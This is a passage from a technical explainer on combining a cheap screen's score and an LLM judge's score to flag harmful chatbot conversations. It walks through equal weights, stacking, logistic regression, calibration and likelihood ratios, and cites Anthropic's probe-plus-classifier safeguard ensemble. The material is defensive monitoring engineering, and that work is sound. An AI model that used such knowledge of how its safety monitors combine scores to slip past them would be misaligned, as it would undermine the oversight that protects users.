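| 0.70 / 0.30 | 2.17 | 0.937 | about 1,300 |
| Judge alone | 2.00 | 0.921 | about 1,190 |

Equal weights lose 1% of the separation, which causes the reviewers to miss fewer than 20 extra harmful conversations. The weights the service copied, 0.7 for the screen and 0.3 for the judge, favour the weaker scorer and cause the reviewers to miss about 210 extra. These weights are still better than using the judge alone, which becomes the better choice only when the screen's weight passes about 0.77.

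Any weight for the screen between 0.25 and 0.59 keeps at least 95% of the best separation. A team that knows only that its judge is somewhat better than its screen could weight the screen 0.4 and the judge 0.6 and lose about 0.2% of that separation. Dawes calls this a *flat maximum*. He points out that even X + 2Y and 2X + Y, which each give double weight to a different input, have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated and have equal spread.

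### Near-equal weights in production

Anthropic uses classifiers to decide whether to stop a harmful exchange with its Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic combines two of them. One is a *probe*, a linear classifier that uses Claude's internal activations as it writes and needs very little compute. The other is a separate small language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Each returns a logit, and the combined score is a weighted average of the two, with weights α and 1 − α.

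The researchers tried this with several pairs of classifiers. They set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then looked for the α that let the fewest harmful exchanges through. The probe and the small classifier made the best pair and did substantially better together than either did alone. An α of 0.5 was close to the best value for this pair. Pairing the small classifier with an even smaller one of the same type helped only modestly.

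The production system weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The paper doesn't explain why Anthropic chose these over equal weights, and the choice may hardly matter. For two uncorrelated scorers of equal strength, using 0.55 and 0.45 instead of equal weights would lower the separation by only 0.5%. The weights also apply only to exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, about 5.5% of traffic, and the system uses the probe alone for the rest.

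Cunningham and colleagues chose α on the same test data they used to report results, so the figures for the tuned combinations may slightly overstate their performance. This matters less for the finding about equal weights, because a weight of 0.5 needs no tuning and still performed nearly as well as the best fixed weight on those data. The best weight could be different on other data.

Anthropic trained both classifiers to predict the same label, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants to copy the result. Training pushes both logits towards the log-odds of the same event, so they start out on roughly the same scale. A classifier's probability and a judge's grade from 1 to 10 are on different scales, and this experiment doesn't support averaging them without first converting them to a common one.

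Other successful averages, such as Apollo's average of two judges, also combine scores from the same kind of scorer. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), several language models scored candidate answers, and the plain average of their scores selected better answers than a single judge did. A weighted average improved on the plain one.

### What to check first

Equal weights are a defensible default for the chat service only after checks show that the two scores use the same scale, increase in the same direction and are about equally predictive.

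Dawes writes that weighting incomparable variables equally without first standardising them "would be nonsensical". Among applicants with a realistic chance of admission, entrance exam scores ran from 500 to 800 and college grades from 3.0 to 4.0. Adding the raw numbers puts an applicant with 750 and 3.3 almost 70 points ahead of one with 680 and 3.7, so the grades barely affect the ranking.

Wainer's recipe is to reverse any predictor that falls as the outcome rises, standardise them all and add them. The service standardises a score by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and neither step needs labels. Because only 2% of the 100,000 conversations are harmful, the standard deviation over all of them is 1.02 for the screen and 1.04 for the judge, almost the same as within each class.

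Adding a second scorer without standardising the scores can give worse results than using the first scorer alone. Suppose the screen's scores are stretched by a factor of 5, like those of the overconfident screen whose log-odds the service had to divide by 5. Equal weights would then give an AUC of 0.906, below the judge's 0.921. Standardising would fix this particular problem.

Signs are easier to check and more damaging to get wrong. Cloudera's judges give high scores to safe inputs, while a typical screen gives high scores to harmful ones. If the chat service added two such scores with equal weights, the AUC would be 0.40, which is worse than chance. A few dozen labelled examples of each class should reveal the mistake, though it is harder to spot with many inputs. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) reports that plain averaging fails badly when features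 differ in direction and meaning.

Similar strength is the condition that most needs evidence. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) lists equal expected performance among the assumptions under which equal weights are optimal, and describes this assumption as a plausible default under uncertainty. For votes between two options, *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives weights proportional to the log-odds of each model's accuracy, so equally accurate models get equal weights. A model that is right 90% of the time would get a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 80% of the time would get 1.39.

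The two scorers don't have to be closely matched in strength. If their scores are uncorrelated and on a common scale, equal weights beat the better scorer alone as long as the weaker scorer has at least 41% of the better one's separation. With the judge at 2.0, the screen needs a separation of about 0.83, which is an AUC of 0.72. The invented screen's separation is 1.5, well above that minimum. Averaging the judge with a screen that scored at random would lower the AUC from 0.92 to 0.84.

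When both scorers return only yes or no, even a small difference between their weights can decide the result. With a threshold of 0.5, weighting the screen at 0.7 and the judge at 0.3 always gives the screen's verdict, and so does weighting them at 0.51 and 0.49. The service would then be paying for a judge that could never change a decision. Equal weights put every disagreement exactly on the threshold, so the service would need a separate rule for those conversations, such as sending them to a reviewer.

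A service with no labels can't check how strong each predictor is. Dawes recommends crude weights when nobody can measure the outcome, but he relies on experts who already have good reason to think each predictor is useful. A team that has just written a policy and a judge prompt doesn't have that knowledge yet.

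## The case for learning the rule from labelled examples

A team that doesn't know how good its screen and judge are can check both against labelled examples, then use the same labels to set the weights. The team fits a second, very small model that takes the two scores and returns the probability that a conversation is harmful. Fitting corrects for each score's scale and direction, so the team doesn't have to decide in advance how to weigh a point from the screen against a point from the judge.

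### Stacking

Wolpert (1992) named this technique in *Stacked Generalization*, and it is now usually called *stacking*. His procedure removes one example from a labelled set, trains several models on the rest and uses each to predict the missing example's label. The predictions and the true label form one row of a new dataset. After this has been repeated for every example, a second-level model is trained on the rows to predict the true label from the first models' predictions.

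Wolpert argued that people who combined models were already doing a crude version of this. Some chose the model with the best record, and others averaged all the models' guesses, which ignores the true answers. He called both methods "extraordinarily dumb" and expected more sophisticated second-level models to do better, perhaps much better. But he admitted that choosing the models and their inputs was a "black art", and that a single model would sometimes beat the combination.

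Breiman (1996), in *Stacked Regressions*, applied the idea to numerical predictions, using least squares to find non-negative weights. According to *Systematic Ensemble Learning for Regression* (2014), his combinations of linear models did better than the best single model chosen by cross-validation. The gain was larger for one of the two types of model, and Breiman suggested this was because that type was less stable.

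Ting and Witten (2011), in *Issues in Stacked Generalization*, studied classification, which is closer to the chat service's problem. They trained three classifiers on each of ten datasets and tried four kinds of second-level model. The simplest, a weighted sum of the classifiers' probabilities, did best. It had a lower error rate than the best single classifier on nine datasets and matched it on the tenth. A decision tree, which can represent much more complicated rules, did worse than the best single classifier on seven datasets.

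The inputs mattered too. When the weighted sum used the classifiers' predicted labels instead of their probabilities, it beat the best single classifier on five datasets and lost on two. The improvement was statistically clear only on the four largest datasets, each with more than 3,000 examples. On the largest, with 20,000, the error rate fell from 25.0% to 20.7%. These results favour keeping the judge's probability, where there is one, and starting with a simple rule.

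### The logistic rule

When the label is yes or no, the usual second-level model is *logistic regression*. It estimates the three numbers that a calibrated probability needs, here called b₀, b₁ and b₂:

log-odds of harm = b₀ + b₁ × screen's score + b₂ × judge's score.

The fitting procedure finds the three numbers that make the observed labels most probable. A conversation given probability p of being harmful adds −ln(p) to the total error if it is harmful and −ln(1 − p) if it is harmless. A harmful conversation with a probability of 0.66 adds about 0.4, while one with a probability of 0.02 adds 3.9, so confident mistakes add the most error.

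This formula is exactly right for the invented service, for a reason that is easiest to see with one score. Call the score x and the separation d. The height of the harmless bell curve at x is proportional to e^(−x²/2), and the height of the harmful one is proportional to e^(−(x − d)²/2). The logarithm of their ratio is

x²/2 − (x − d)²/2 = d × x − d²/2.

The x² terms cancel because the two curves have the same width, so the log-odds follow a straight line, rising by d for each extra point of score. The line is 1.5 × score − 1.125 for the screen and 2.0 × score − 2 for the judge.

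If the within-class correlation r is 0, the two lines simply add up. The base rate of 2% contributes ln(0.02/0.98), or −3.89. The full rule is

log-odds of harm = −7.02 + 1.5 × screen's score + 2.0 × judge's score.

A conversation that scores 1.8 on the screen and 2.5 on the judge has log-odds of −7.02 + 2.7 + 5.0 = 0.68, which is a probability of 0.66. The screen's score alone would give a probability of 0.09, and the judge's alone 0.29. No weighted average of 0.09 and 0.29 can reach 0.66, but 0.66 is the right answer when the two scores are independent pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion.

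With correlated scores, the weights come from a more general formula:

weights = Σ⁻¹ × (mean scores of harmful conversations − mean scores of harmless ones).

Σ is the *covariance matrix*, a small table with the variance of each score and the covariance between them, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The derivation is the same as before, and the squared terms again cancel as long as both classes have the same covariance matrix. For the invented service the formula gives

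b₁ = (1.5 − 2.0r) / (1 − r²) and b₂ = (2.0 − 1.5r) / (1 − r²).

If r is 0.5, the weights fall to 0.67 and 1.67, the intercept becomes −6.06, and the same conversation has a probability of 0.33, because the two high scores partly repeat the same evidence. Logistic regression learns this overlap from the labels, so the service doesn't have to measure r separately.

Real scores won't follow the assumptions exactly. If the harmful scores are more spread out than the harmless ones, the x² terms don't cancel and the line bends. If the two scores are more strongly correlated in one class than in the other, a term with their product is left over. The team can add squares and products of the scores to the regression as inputs. The basic rule works whenever the log-odds rise in a straight line with each score, even if the scores aren't normal.

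The fitted rule also solves several of the problems with hand-picked weights. If someone multiplied the screen's scores by 5 before fitting, b₁ would be 0.3 instead of 1.5 and every probability would stay the same. If the judge gave its highest scores to safe conversations, b₂ would be negative. When the regression has an intercept and no penalty, its probabilities add up to the number of positives in the training data, which fixed weights don't guarantee.

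Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used the same formula to combine people with language models. Neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models chose which of two versions of a research abstract had the real results. Each input to the regression was a person's or model's confidence, positive if they chose one version and negative if they chose the other. The people were slightly less accurate than the models, but adding a person improved every model and every group of models. The regression took seconds to fit, while a more elaborate Bayesian method would have taken 12 to 13 days and did worse on the three human-model pairs.

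### Fitting it step by step

The service needs a set of labelled conversations with a score from both the screen and the judge.

1. Turn the judge's answers into probabilities of harm. If the judge says "harmful" with a confidence of 0.95, the probability is 0.95. If it says "harmless" with a confidence of 0.95, the probability is 0.05. Without this step, the judge's surest yes and its surest no would look identical.
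2. Choose a scale for each score. Probabilities should usually go into the regression as log-odds, so that differences between low scores still count. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need a limit first. Limits of 0.01 and 0.99 correspond to log-odds of about −4.6 and +4.6. A grade from 1 to 10 can go in as it is, or each grade can have its own weight if there are enough labels.
3. Get the screen's scores from a version of the screen that didn't train on these conversations.
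4. Fit b₀, b₁ and b₂ on one part of the labels.
5. Calibrate the result on a second part, for example by dividing all the log-odds by one constant. The team can also choose its threshold here.
6. Test the finished rule once on the remaining labels, alongside the screen alone, the judge alone and equal weights. If the team changes the rule after seeing the results, it needs new labels for an honest test.

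The conversion in the first step requires no extra resources, and *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* recommends it in every case. That study's proportions would divide 1,000 labels into 525 for fitting, 175 for calibration and 300 for testing.

Closely related conversations should stay in the same part of the data. Yáñez and colleagues had 503 human answers to 100 test cases, so they left all the answers to a case out of training when they tested on it. If the chat service has 50 near-identical messages from one spam campaign and spreads them over all three parts, the test will mostly measure how well the rule recognises that campaign.

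### When the screen has already seen the answers

The third step is the easiest to get wrong. A classifier is usually more accurate on its own training examples than on new ones because it has partly memorised them. If the team fits the rule on those examples, the classifier looks more accurate than it is and gets too much weight. *Max-Margin Stacking and Sparse Regularization for Linear Classifier Combination and Selection* (2011) gives this as the reason for using cross-validation when stacking classifiers.

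Suppose the screen's separation is 3.0 on its training conversations but 1.5 on new ones. With r at 0, a regression on the training conversations would give weights of about 3.0 for the screen and 2.0 for the judge, with an intercept of −10.39. On new conversations the AUC would fall from 0.961 to 0.952, which a team might not notice. The probabilities would be affected more, and a new conversation with a screen score of 3 and a judge score of 0 would be rated 20% likely to be harmful when the true probability is 7%.

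To fix this, the team can divide the labelled conversations into, say, five groups, train the screen on four of them, and score the fifth. It repeats this until every conversation has a score from a screen that wasn't trained on it. It then fits the rule on those scores and trains the final screen on all the labelled conversations. A team that buys its screen from another company can't do this, but it can fit the rule on labelled conversations that are newer than the screen.

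A judge that wasn't trained on these labels can still have the same problem because of its prompt. If the team rewrote the prompt until the judge agreed with 200 labelled conversations, or included some of them as examples, the judge will look more accurate on those 200 than it would on new conversations.

### From one weight to a tree

Logistic regression aims for good probabilities. A team with a different aim, or with few labels, might prefer another way of fitting the rule.

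A team that only needs a ranking can standardise the two scores and search for a single weight, trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and keeping the one that does best on the labels. This lets the team choose the measure it cares about, such as the number of harmful conversations in the top 5,000. Cunningham and colleagues tuned the weight for Anthropic's classifiers this way. But such a measure depends on relatively few conversations, and performance changes so little near the best weight that chance may decide between 0.40 and 0.50. The search also doesn't produce a probability.

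With few labels, the main worry is noise in the weights. The team can reduce it by pulling the weights towards each other. For two standardised scores, the weighted sum in the logistic rule can also be written as

m × (screen + judge) + δ × (screen − judge),

where m is the average of b₁ and b₂, and δ is half the difference between them. In the invented service, with r at 0, m is 1.75 and δ is −0.25. The team adds a penalty of λδ² to the error that the regression minimises. A very large λ forces δ to 0 and gives equal weights, with an overall size and intercept that still fit the labels. A λ of 0 gives ordinary logistic regression. Cross-validation can choose a value in between, so a team that likes equal weights can keep them as a starting point and let the labels argue for something else.

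Most software has a slightly different penalty, which pulls each weight towards 0. This also reduces noise, but it keeps the rule's probabilities too close to the base rate. The calibration step can correct much of that.

Requiring weights to be non-negative prevents a rule in which a higher harm score from the screen makes a conversation less suspicious, which would be hard to explain to a reviewer. A negative weight can be correct in theory. In the invented service, b₁ is negative when r is above 0.75, because subtracting some of the screen's score then removes an error that the judge shares with it. In a small sample, though, a negative weight is often just noise. Breiman needed the non-negativity restriction to make stacking reliable for numerical predictions. Ting and Witten found that it made almost no difference to error rates, but they still preferred it because the weights were easier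 to interpret.

An interaction term, which is the product of the two scores, helps when the usefulness of one score depends on the value of the other. For example, the screen's score might be very informative for conversations that the judge scores as borderline and much less informative for the rest. The term, b₃ × screen × judge, adds one more weight to learn. Decision trees can learn rules such as "if the judge's grade is above 7, ignore the screen". They suit teams with many labels and good reason to expect sharp boundaries. A single tree gives the same score to every conversation that ends up on the same branch, which creates ties in the review queue.

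### Ten questions for the same judge

In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng compare averaging with logistic regression for scores from language models. They tested nine models on three yes-or-no datasets. BoolQ asks questions about short texts, and PubMedQA asks questions about biomedical research. In MNLI, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, and the positives are the pairs where it doesn't. The researchers excluded two of the 27 combinations of model and dataset because too many answers were unreadable, which left 25.

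The simplest score was the model's stated confidence in its answer, converted to a probability. The researchers also collected ten scores for every item, either by asking each model ten narrower questions, such as whether the two sentences shared many words, or by asking the original question in ten wordings. They then averaged the ten scores or fitted a logistic regression to them. The table shows the average *PR-AUC*, the area under the curve that plots the share of flagged items that are positive against the share of positives found. A random score would get about 0.62 to 0.66 because that was the share of positives.

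| Dataset | Ten narrow questions, averaged | Ten narrow questions, regression | Ten wordings, averaged | Ten wordings, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.844 | 0.857 | 0.895 | 0.928 |
| MNLI | 0.462 | 0.912 | 0.587 | 0.945 |
| PubMedQA | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.847 | 0.890 |

Regression did better in every row, and the difference was very large for the narrow questions on MNLI. The average of 0.462 is well below what a random score would get, although the study describes it as close to chance. For some questions, a high score suggested a negative. For example, a high score for shared words suggests that the second sentence follows from the first, which makes the pair a negative, and the regression gave this question a large negative weight.

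When the researchers corrected the directions by hand, the average on MNLI rose from 0.51 to 0.82. The starting figure differs from the one in the table, and the study doesn't explain why. The corrected average was still well below the regression, so unequal weights also helped. Labels help set both the directions and the weights, but correcting the directions takes far fewer labels.

The same study contains the best evidence against learned rules. The regression on ten narrow questions ranked items better than the model's single stated confidence in only 4 of the 25 combinations, and the regression on ten wordings in 9. Both needed ten calls to the model instead of one. Mostly weaker models improved. Llama 8B rose from 0.799 to 0.952 on MNLI with the ten wordings, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.976 to 0.772 on BoolQ with the narrow questions.

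This result is evidence against replacing a good judge with a collection of weak signals. It is weaker evidence against adding a screen to a judge, because the regressions didn't have the single stated confidence as an input. The chat service's regression does include the judge's score, so if the screen were useless, the regression could give it a weight near 0 and rely on the judge, with only a small loss from estimation error.

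Learned rules had a more consistent advantage in the number of thresholds they offered, which the researchers counted as the different confidence levels a team could use as a cutoff for accepting a model's answer automatically. The models' stated confidence had a median of 6 levels, and 58% of items typically shared the most common one. With the narrow questions and a calibrated regression, the median was 228. Asking the models for three decimal places didn't help, and it made the ranking worse in all six cases they tried. For the chat service, a screen with a continuous score could break many of the judge's ties at almost no extra cost.

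The positives made up more than 60% of these datasets, compared with 2% in the chat service, and the study leaves such rare positives as an open question.

### Weights tuned on graded answers

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, CVS Health's researchers tuned weights for up to ten scorers, requiring that no weight be negative and that the weights add up to 1. A team can choose the weights that give the highest AUC and then set the threshold, or choose the weights and threshold together to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of flags that are correct against the share of cases found.

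The researchers tested this on six sets of 1,000 questions, tuning on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest. For answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the tuned combination had the best or second-best AUC on four of the six sets. Its F1 score was higher than that of the best single scorer on one set, the same on two, and between 0.01 and 0.04 lower on three. The tuned combination therefore seldom beat the best single scorer, but it came close on most sets, which is useful to a team that doesn't yet know which scorer is best.

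The researchers also tried logistic regression and found that most of the individual scorers outperformed it, though they mention this only in a footnote, without figures. The result is surprising because a regression can match the best scorer by giving all the others a weight of 0. Many of the scorers measured nearly the same thing, which makes their separate weights hard to estimate, but that alone shouldn't cause such a poor result with about 800 examples. Without more detail, it is hard to know whether the problem was the method or the way they applied it. The restricted weights did perform reliably on the same data.

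The judges in this test were also weak. On one set of arithmetic problems, the better judge had an AUC of 0.51, barely above chance. Newer judge models may need much more weight.

### Weights that change from item to item

All of these rules use the same weights for every conversation, which can fail, as an example from the study by Sun, Sun and Geng shows. GPT-4o mini gave two MNLI items the same probability of being positive, 0.85, and gave similar answers to the narrow questions about them. The regression lowered the first item's probability to 0.09 and the second's to 0.13. This corrected a mistake on the first item, which was a negative, but created one on the second, which was a positive. A rule that uses only these scores is unlikely to tell the two items apart, but one that also uses the text might.

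Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, tried this at the bank Wells Fargo with a system called LLM Jury-on-Demand. For each of ten judges, they trained a model of many small decision trees to predict whether the judge's score would be close to a human expert's. The inputs were features of the text, such as its length, readability and topic. For each new item, the system selects the judges with the highest predicted reliability and weights their scores in proportion to it. For example, two selected judges with predicted reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 get weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

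One task was to grade whether the documents a model had looked up supported an answer. The system's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the human scores, compared with 0.65 for fixed regression weights, 0.63 for the best single judge and 0.58 for a plain average. One reason is that some judges got much worse as answers got longer. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the top grade to too many long, unsupported answers, and the system learned to leave it out for long answers.

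Fixed weights did badly on another task, which was to grade whether answers were complete. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Dataset | Plain average | Fixed regression weights | Best single judge | Jury-on-Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| ASQA | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| QASPER | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The regression was worse than the plain average on all three datasets, even though Li and colleagues trained it on human scores. Except perhaps on QASPER, the differences are small compared with the variation between their ten runs, but they give no reason to think fitted weights always help. Jury-on-Demand was clearly better only on ASQA.

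The system needs human scores for every task and every quality it grades, and what it learned carried over only partly to new subject areas. Its definition of reliability could also count a judge that always grades one point too high as unreliable, even if the judge ranks every answer perfectly and subtracting a point would correct its scores.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) also lets the weights vary, but bases them on the judges' uncertainty instead of features of the text. Six small language models each give a probability for every grade, and a small neural network uses these probabilities to set each judge's weight for that item. The system then takes a weighted geometric mean of the probabilities and calculates the expected grade. With only two grades, harmful and harmless, this would amount to taking a weighted average of the judges' log-odds and dividing it by 0.7, which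 makes the result more extreme.

Over ten test conditions, the learned rule's average rank correlation with human grades was 0.383, compared with 0.304 when all six judges had equal weights. Two simpler alternatives both reached 0.341. One used the best single judge in each condition, and the other used fixed weights based on the size and correlation of the judges' errors. The researchers consider the learned rule's advantage over both inconclusive. When they added six more conditions, its advantage of 0.039 over the best single judge was statistically significant, but its advantage of 0.025 over the fixed weights was not. Some of the 16 conditions share data, so they provide less independent evidence than 16 separate tests would.

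The tests in this study most relevant to the chat service add a different kind of scorer to a pool of language model judges. Adding a reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, raised the correlation on one dataset from 0.533 to 0.545. For translations, Liu and colleagues added COMET, a specialised model that scores translation quality. COMET had a correlation of 0.433 by itself and 0.393 when averaged with the judges using equal weights. The learned system's correlation was 0.247 without COMET and fell to 0.162 with it. The researchers suggest that COMET's probabilities behaved too differently from those of the judges. They could detect the problem from their validation labels, which favoured using COMET alone. The chat service's screen is also a specialised model, so the final test should always include the screen alone and the judge alone.

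## The case for calibrating each score and adding the evidence

Combining COMET with language model judges may have failed because their probabilities weren't comparable. A third group of researchers would address that problem first by converting each score separately into a calibrated probability, or into a measure of how strongly it indicates harm. They would then combine the results using a rule derived from probability theory. If the two scores are independent among harmful conversations and also among harmless ones, the rule is to add the evidence from each, and nobody has to choose or fit any weights.

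### Adding evidence

The *likelihood ratio* of a score is how many times more common the score is among harmful conversations than among harmless ones. If the screen gives a certain high score to 20% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones, that score has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the judge gives a certain high grade to 20% of harmful conversations and 2% of harmless ones, that grade has a likelihood ratio of 10.

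Of the service's 100,000 conversations, 2,000 are harmful. The screen gives its high score to 400 of these and to 980 harmless ones, so the probability that a conversation with that score is harmful is 400/1,380, or 0.29. The judge gives its high grade to 400 harmful conversations and 1,960 harmless ones, so the probability that a conversation with that grade is harmful is 400/2,360, or 0.17.

The screen gives a high score to 400 harmful conversations and 980 harmless ones. If the two scores are independent within each class, the judge also gives its high grade to 20% of those harmful conversations (80) and 2% of the harmless ones (about 20). A conversation that gets both high scores therefore has a probability of about 0.80 of being harmful.

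The general rule comes from Bayes' theorem:

odds of harm = prior odds × P(both scores | harmful) / P(both scores | harmless).

The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at a score, here 1 to 49. Independence within each class means that the probability of both scores is the product of their separate probabilities. The fraction then splits into two likelihood ratios, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

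log-odds of harm = log-odds of the base rate + log LR(screen) + log LR(judge).

In the example, the total log-odds are −3.89 + 3.00 + 2.30 = 1.41, which is a probability of 0.80. Averaging the two calibrated probabilities with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.25, and no weighted average could exceed 0.29, the higher of the two.

Adding the log-odds of two calibrated probabilities is an easy mistake. Each probability already includes the low base rate, so the sum counts it twice. Here, −0.90 and −1.59 add to −2.49, a probability of 0.08, so two suspicious scores make the conversation look safer than either score does alone. Subtracting one copy of the base rate's log-odds, −3.89, restores the answer of 0.80.

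### Turning a score into a probability

Few screens or judges return likelihood ratios, so the service has to estimate them from labels. Suppose it has labelled 400 conversations, deliberately including more harmful ones than a random sample would contain, and the judge gave them only four different scores. The last four columns show the probability that each calibration method assigns to each score.

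| Judge's score | Labelled | Harmful | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | One bin per score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 200 | 4 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 12 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.175 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 9 | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.175 | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 80 | 48 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every score by one constant, T. The service used a T of 5 earlier for its overconfident screen, and here the best T is about 2. The method assumes that scores are wrong only in being too extreme or not extreme enough, so it can't move a score across 0.5. The judge's score of 0.60 becomes 0.55, although only 20% of the conversations with that score are harmful.

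*Platt scaling* adds a second number, which shifts all the scores up or down:

log-odds of harm = a × log-odds of the score + b.

Platt scaling is the logistic rule with only one score. For these labels, a is 0.74 and b is −1.98. The method assumes a straight line, which is exactly right when harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width. It smooths out the reversal in the middle of the table, where conversations scored 0.60 were harmful more often than those scored 0.80. With 12 cases against 9, that reversal is probably due to chance.

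*Isotonic regression* assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function that best fits the labels, merging neighbouring scores where the higher one has a lower observed rate of harm. The 0.60 and 0.80 groups together have 21 harmful conversations out of 120, so both get 0.175, which ties two scores that used to be distinct. When the screen's scores are continuous and there are few labels, the function also tends to follow noise, and its lowest and highest values can be exactly 0 or 1.

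*Binning* divides the scores into groups and estimates the share of harmful conversations in each. It doesn't assume any order between groups, but it treats all scores within a group alike. It works poorly for the screen, because a bin from 0 to 0.1 would hold most of the traffic and erase the difference between 0.001 and 0.09. It works much better for a judge that gives only a few distinct scores.

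Binning also removes the need to invent a scale. The Singapore researchers had to choose a score of 0.8 for an attack verdict with medium confidence. With enough labels, they could instead have counted how often each of the six combinations of verdict and confidence was right. For a judge that answers only yes or no, binning, isotonic regression and Platt scaling all give the same two probabilities, provided items marked "yes" are harmful more often than items marked "no".

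The likelihood ratio comes from the same counts. The labelled sample has 73 harmful and 327 harmless conversations. The judge gave 0.95 to 66% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 6.7. At the service's real base rate of 2%, a conversation that the judge scores 0.95 therefore has a probability of about 0.12 of being harmful. If a bin contained no harmful conversations, its ratio would be 0, and no score from the screen could outweigh it. Adding half a conversation of each kind to every bin prevents this.

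### How overconfident judges are

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models as judges in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Each model had to choose between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one in 350 pairs. The researchers measured confidence in three ways. They asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, asked it the same question ten times and counted how often it gave its most common answer, and, for some models, used the token probabilities.

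The table shows the *expected calibration error*. To calculate it, the researchers grouped the choices by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

| Judge | Accuracy when stating confidence | Error, stated confidence | Error, ten repeats | Error, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77% | 12 points | 7 points | 7 points |
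| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 points | 35 points | 34 points |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 39 points | 47 points | 45 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42% | 47 points | 54 points | 54 points |

Asking the same question ten times gave worse results for three of these four judges, since a model can repeat the same mistake each time. Token probabilities were little better than repetition, so a designer can't avoid overconfidence just by ignoring what the judge writes.

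Six of the 14 judges scored below 50%, and Mistral-Nemo scored only 20%. Guessing would get half the pairs right, so poor judgement probably wasn't the only cause. The order of the answers or the way the test was scored may have contributed, for example. That makes the largest calibration errors hard to interpret. The errors of the judges that did well on the task are more trustworthy, and these are smaller but still substantial. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

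Tian and colleagues gave the judges' choices and explanations to another language model, which made the final choice. They didn't try recalibration. With Qwen3-235B making the final choice, accuracy rose to 86% and the calibration error fell to 6 points. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 50% and the error was 44 points, so the method depends heavily on which model combines the judgments.

### What recalibration repaired

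Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested recalibration directly. Their judges estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The answers came from eight kinds of task, including school mathematics, programming and summarisation, with 40 answers per task. The researchers fitted each calibration method on either 24 labelled answers from a different task or 16 from the same task, then tested it on 24 others.

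They measured the results with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

| Judges | No recalibration | Platt scaling, another task | Platt scaling, same task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
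| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

Sixteen labels from the right task helped every group. Labels from the wrong task made the better judges' probabilities worse on average, presumably because those probabilities needed less correction and a wrong correction could do more harm.

For the small judges, temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling. With the same 16 labels it reached 0.243, and it made the score worse in 9% of cases, compared with 12% for Platt scaling. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, which helps when there are so few labels. On another task, a fifth of the Platt scaling fits had a slope a close to 0, which gives nearly every answer the same probability.

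However, a Brier score of 0.243 is hardly better than the 0.25 from always predicting 0.5. Recalibration removed most of the small judges' false confidence, but they remained weak, with an average AUC of 0.61 before and after. Neither temperature scaling nor Platt scaling with a positive slope changes the order of a judge's scores, so any improvement in the chat service's review queue has to come from combining the scores.

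Better probabilities didn't always lead to better decisions either. In one test, the system accepted an answer if its probability was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained for a fixed penalty. Platt scaling, fitted on the other tasks, pushed so many scores below 0.5 that the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

These tests are small, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only large commercial model, and none of the labels came from people. But Afrin and Shihab also prove, independently of these tests, that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from it or some assumption about it. Suppose every conversation gets the same score, and either a quarter or three quarters of them are harmful. The unlabelled scores are identical in both cases, so any probability the service chooses will be wrong by at least 0.25 in one of them.

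### Why averaging calibrated scores fails

Averaging two calibrated scores undoes their calibration unless the scores always agree. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved this in *Combining probability forecasts* for any weighted average that uses both scores.

A short calculation shows why. Let y be 1 for a harmful conversation and 0 for a harmless one, let p and q be the two calibrated probabilities, and let m = wp + (1 − w)q be their average. Among conversations given probability p, a share p are harmful, so the mean of y × p over all conversations equals the mean of p². The same is true of q. The mean of y × m is therefore

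w × mean of p² + (1 − w) × mean of q².

If m were calibrated, this would have to equal the mean of m². But the mean of m² is smaller by w(1 − w) times the mean of (p − q)², so the two are equal only if p and q never differ. Because the mean of m² is smaller, the real risk varies more than the average does, and the average is too close to the middle at both ends.

The earlier example has exactly this pattern. Each scorer now returns only "high", as before, or "low", and the probabilities for each are calibrated.

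| Screen, judge | Conversations | Harmful | True probability | Average with 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
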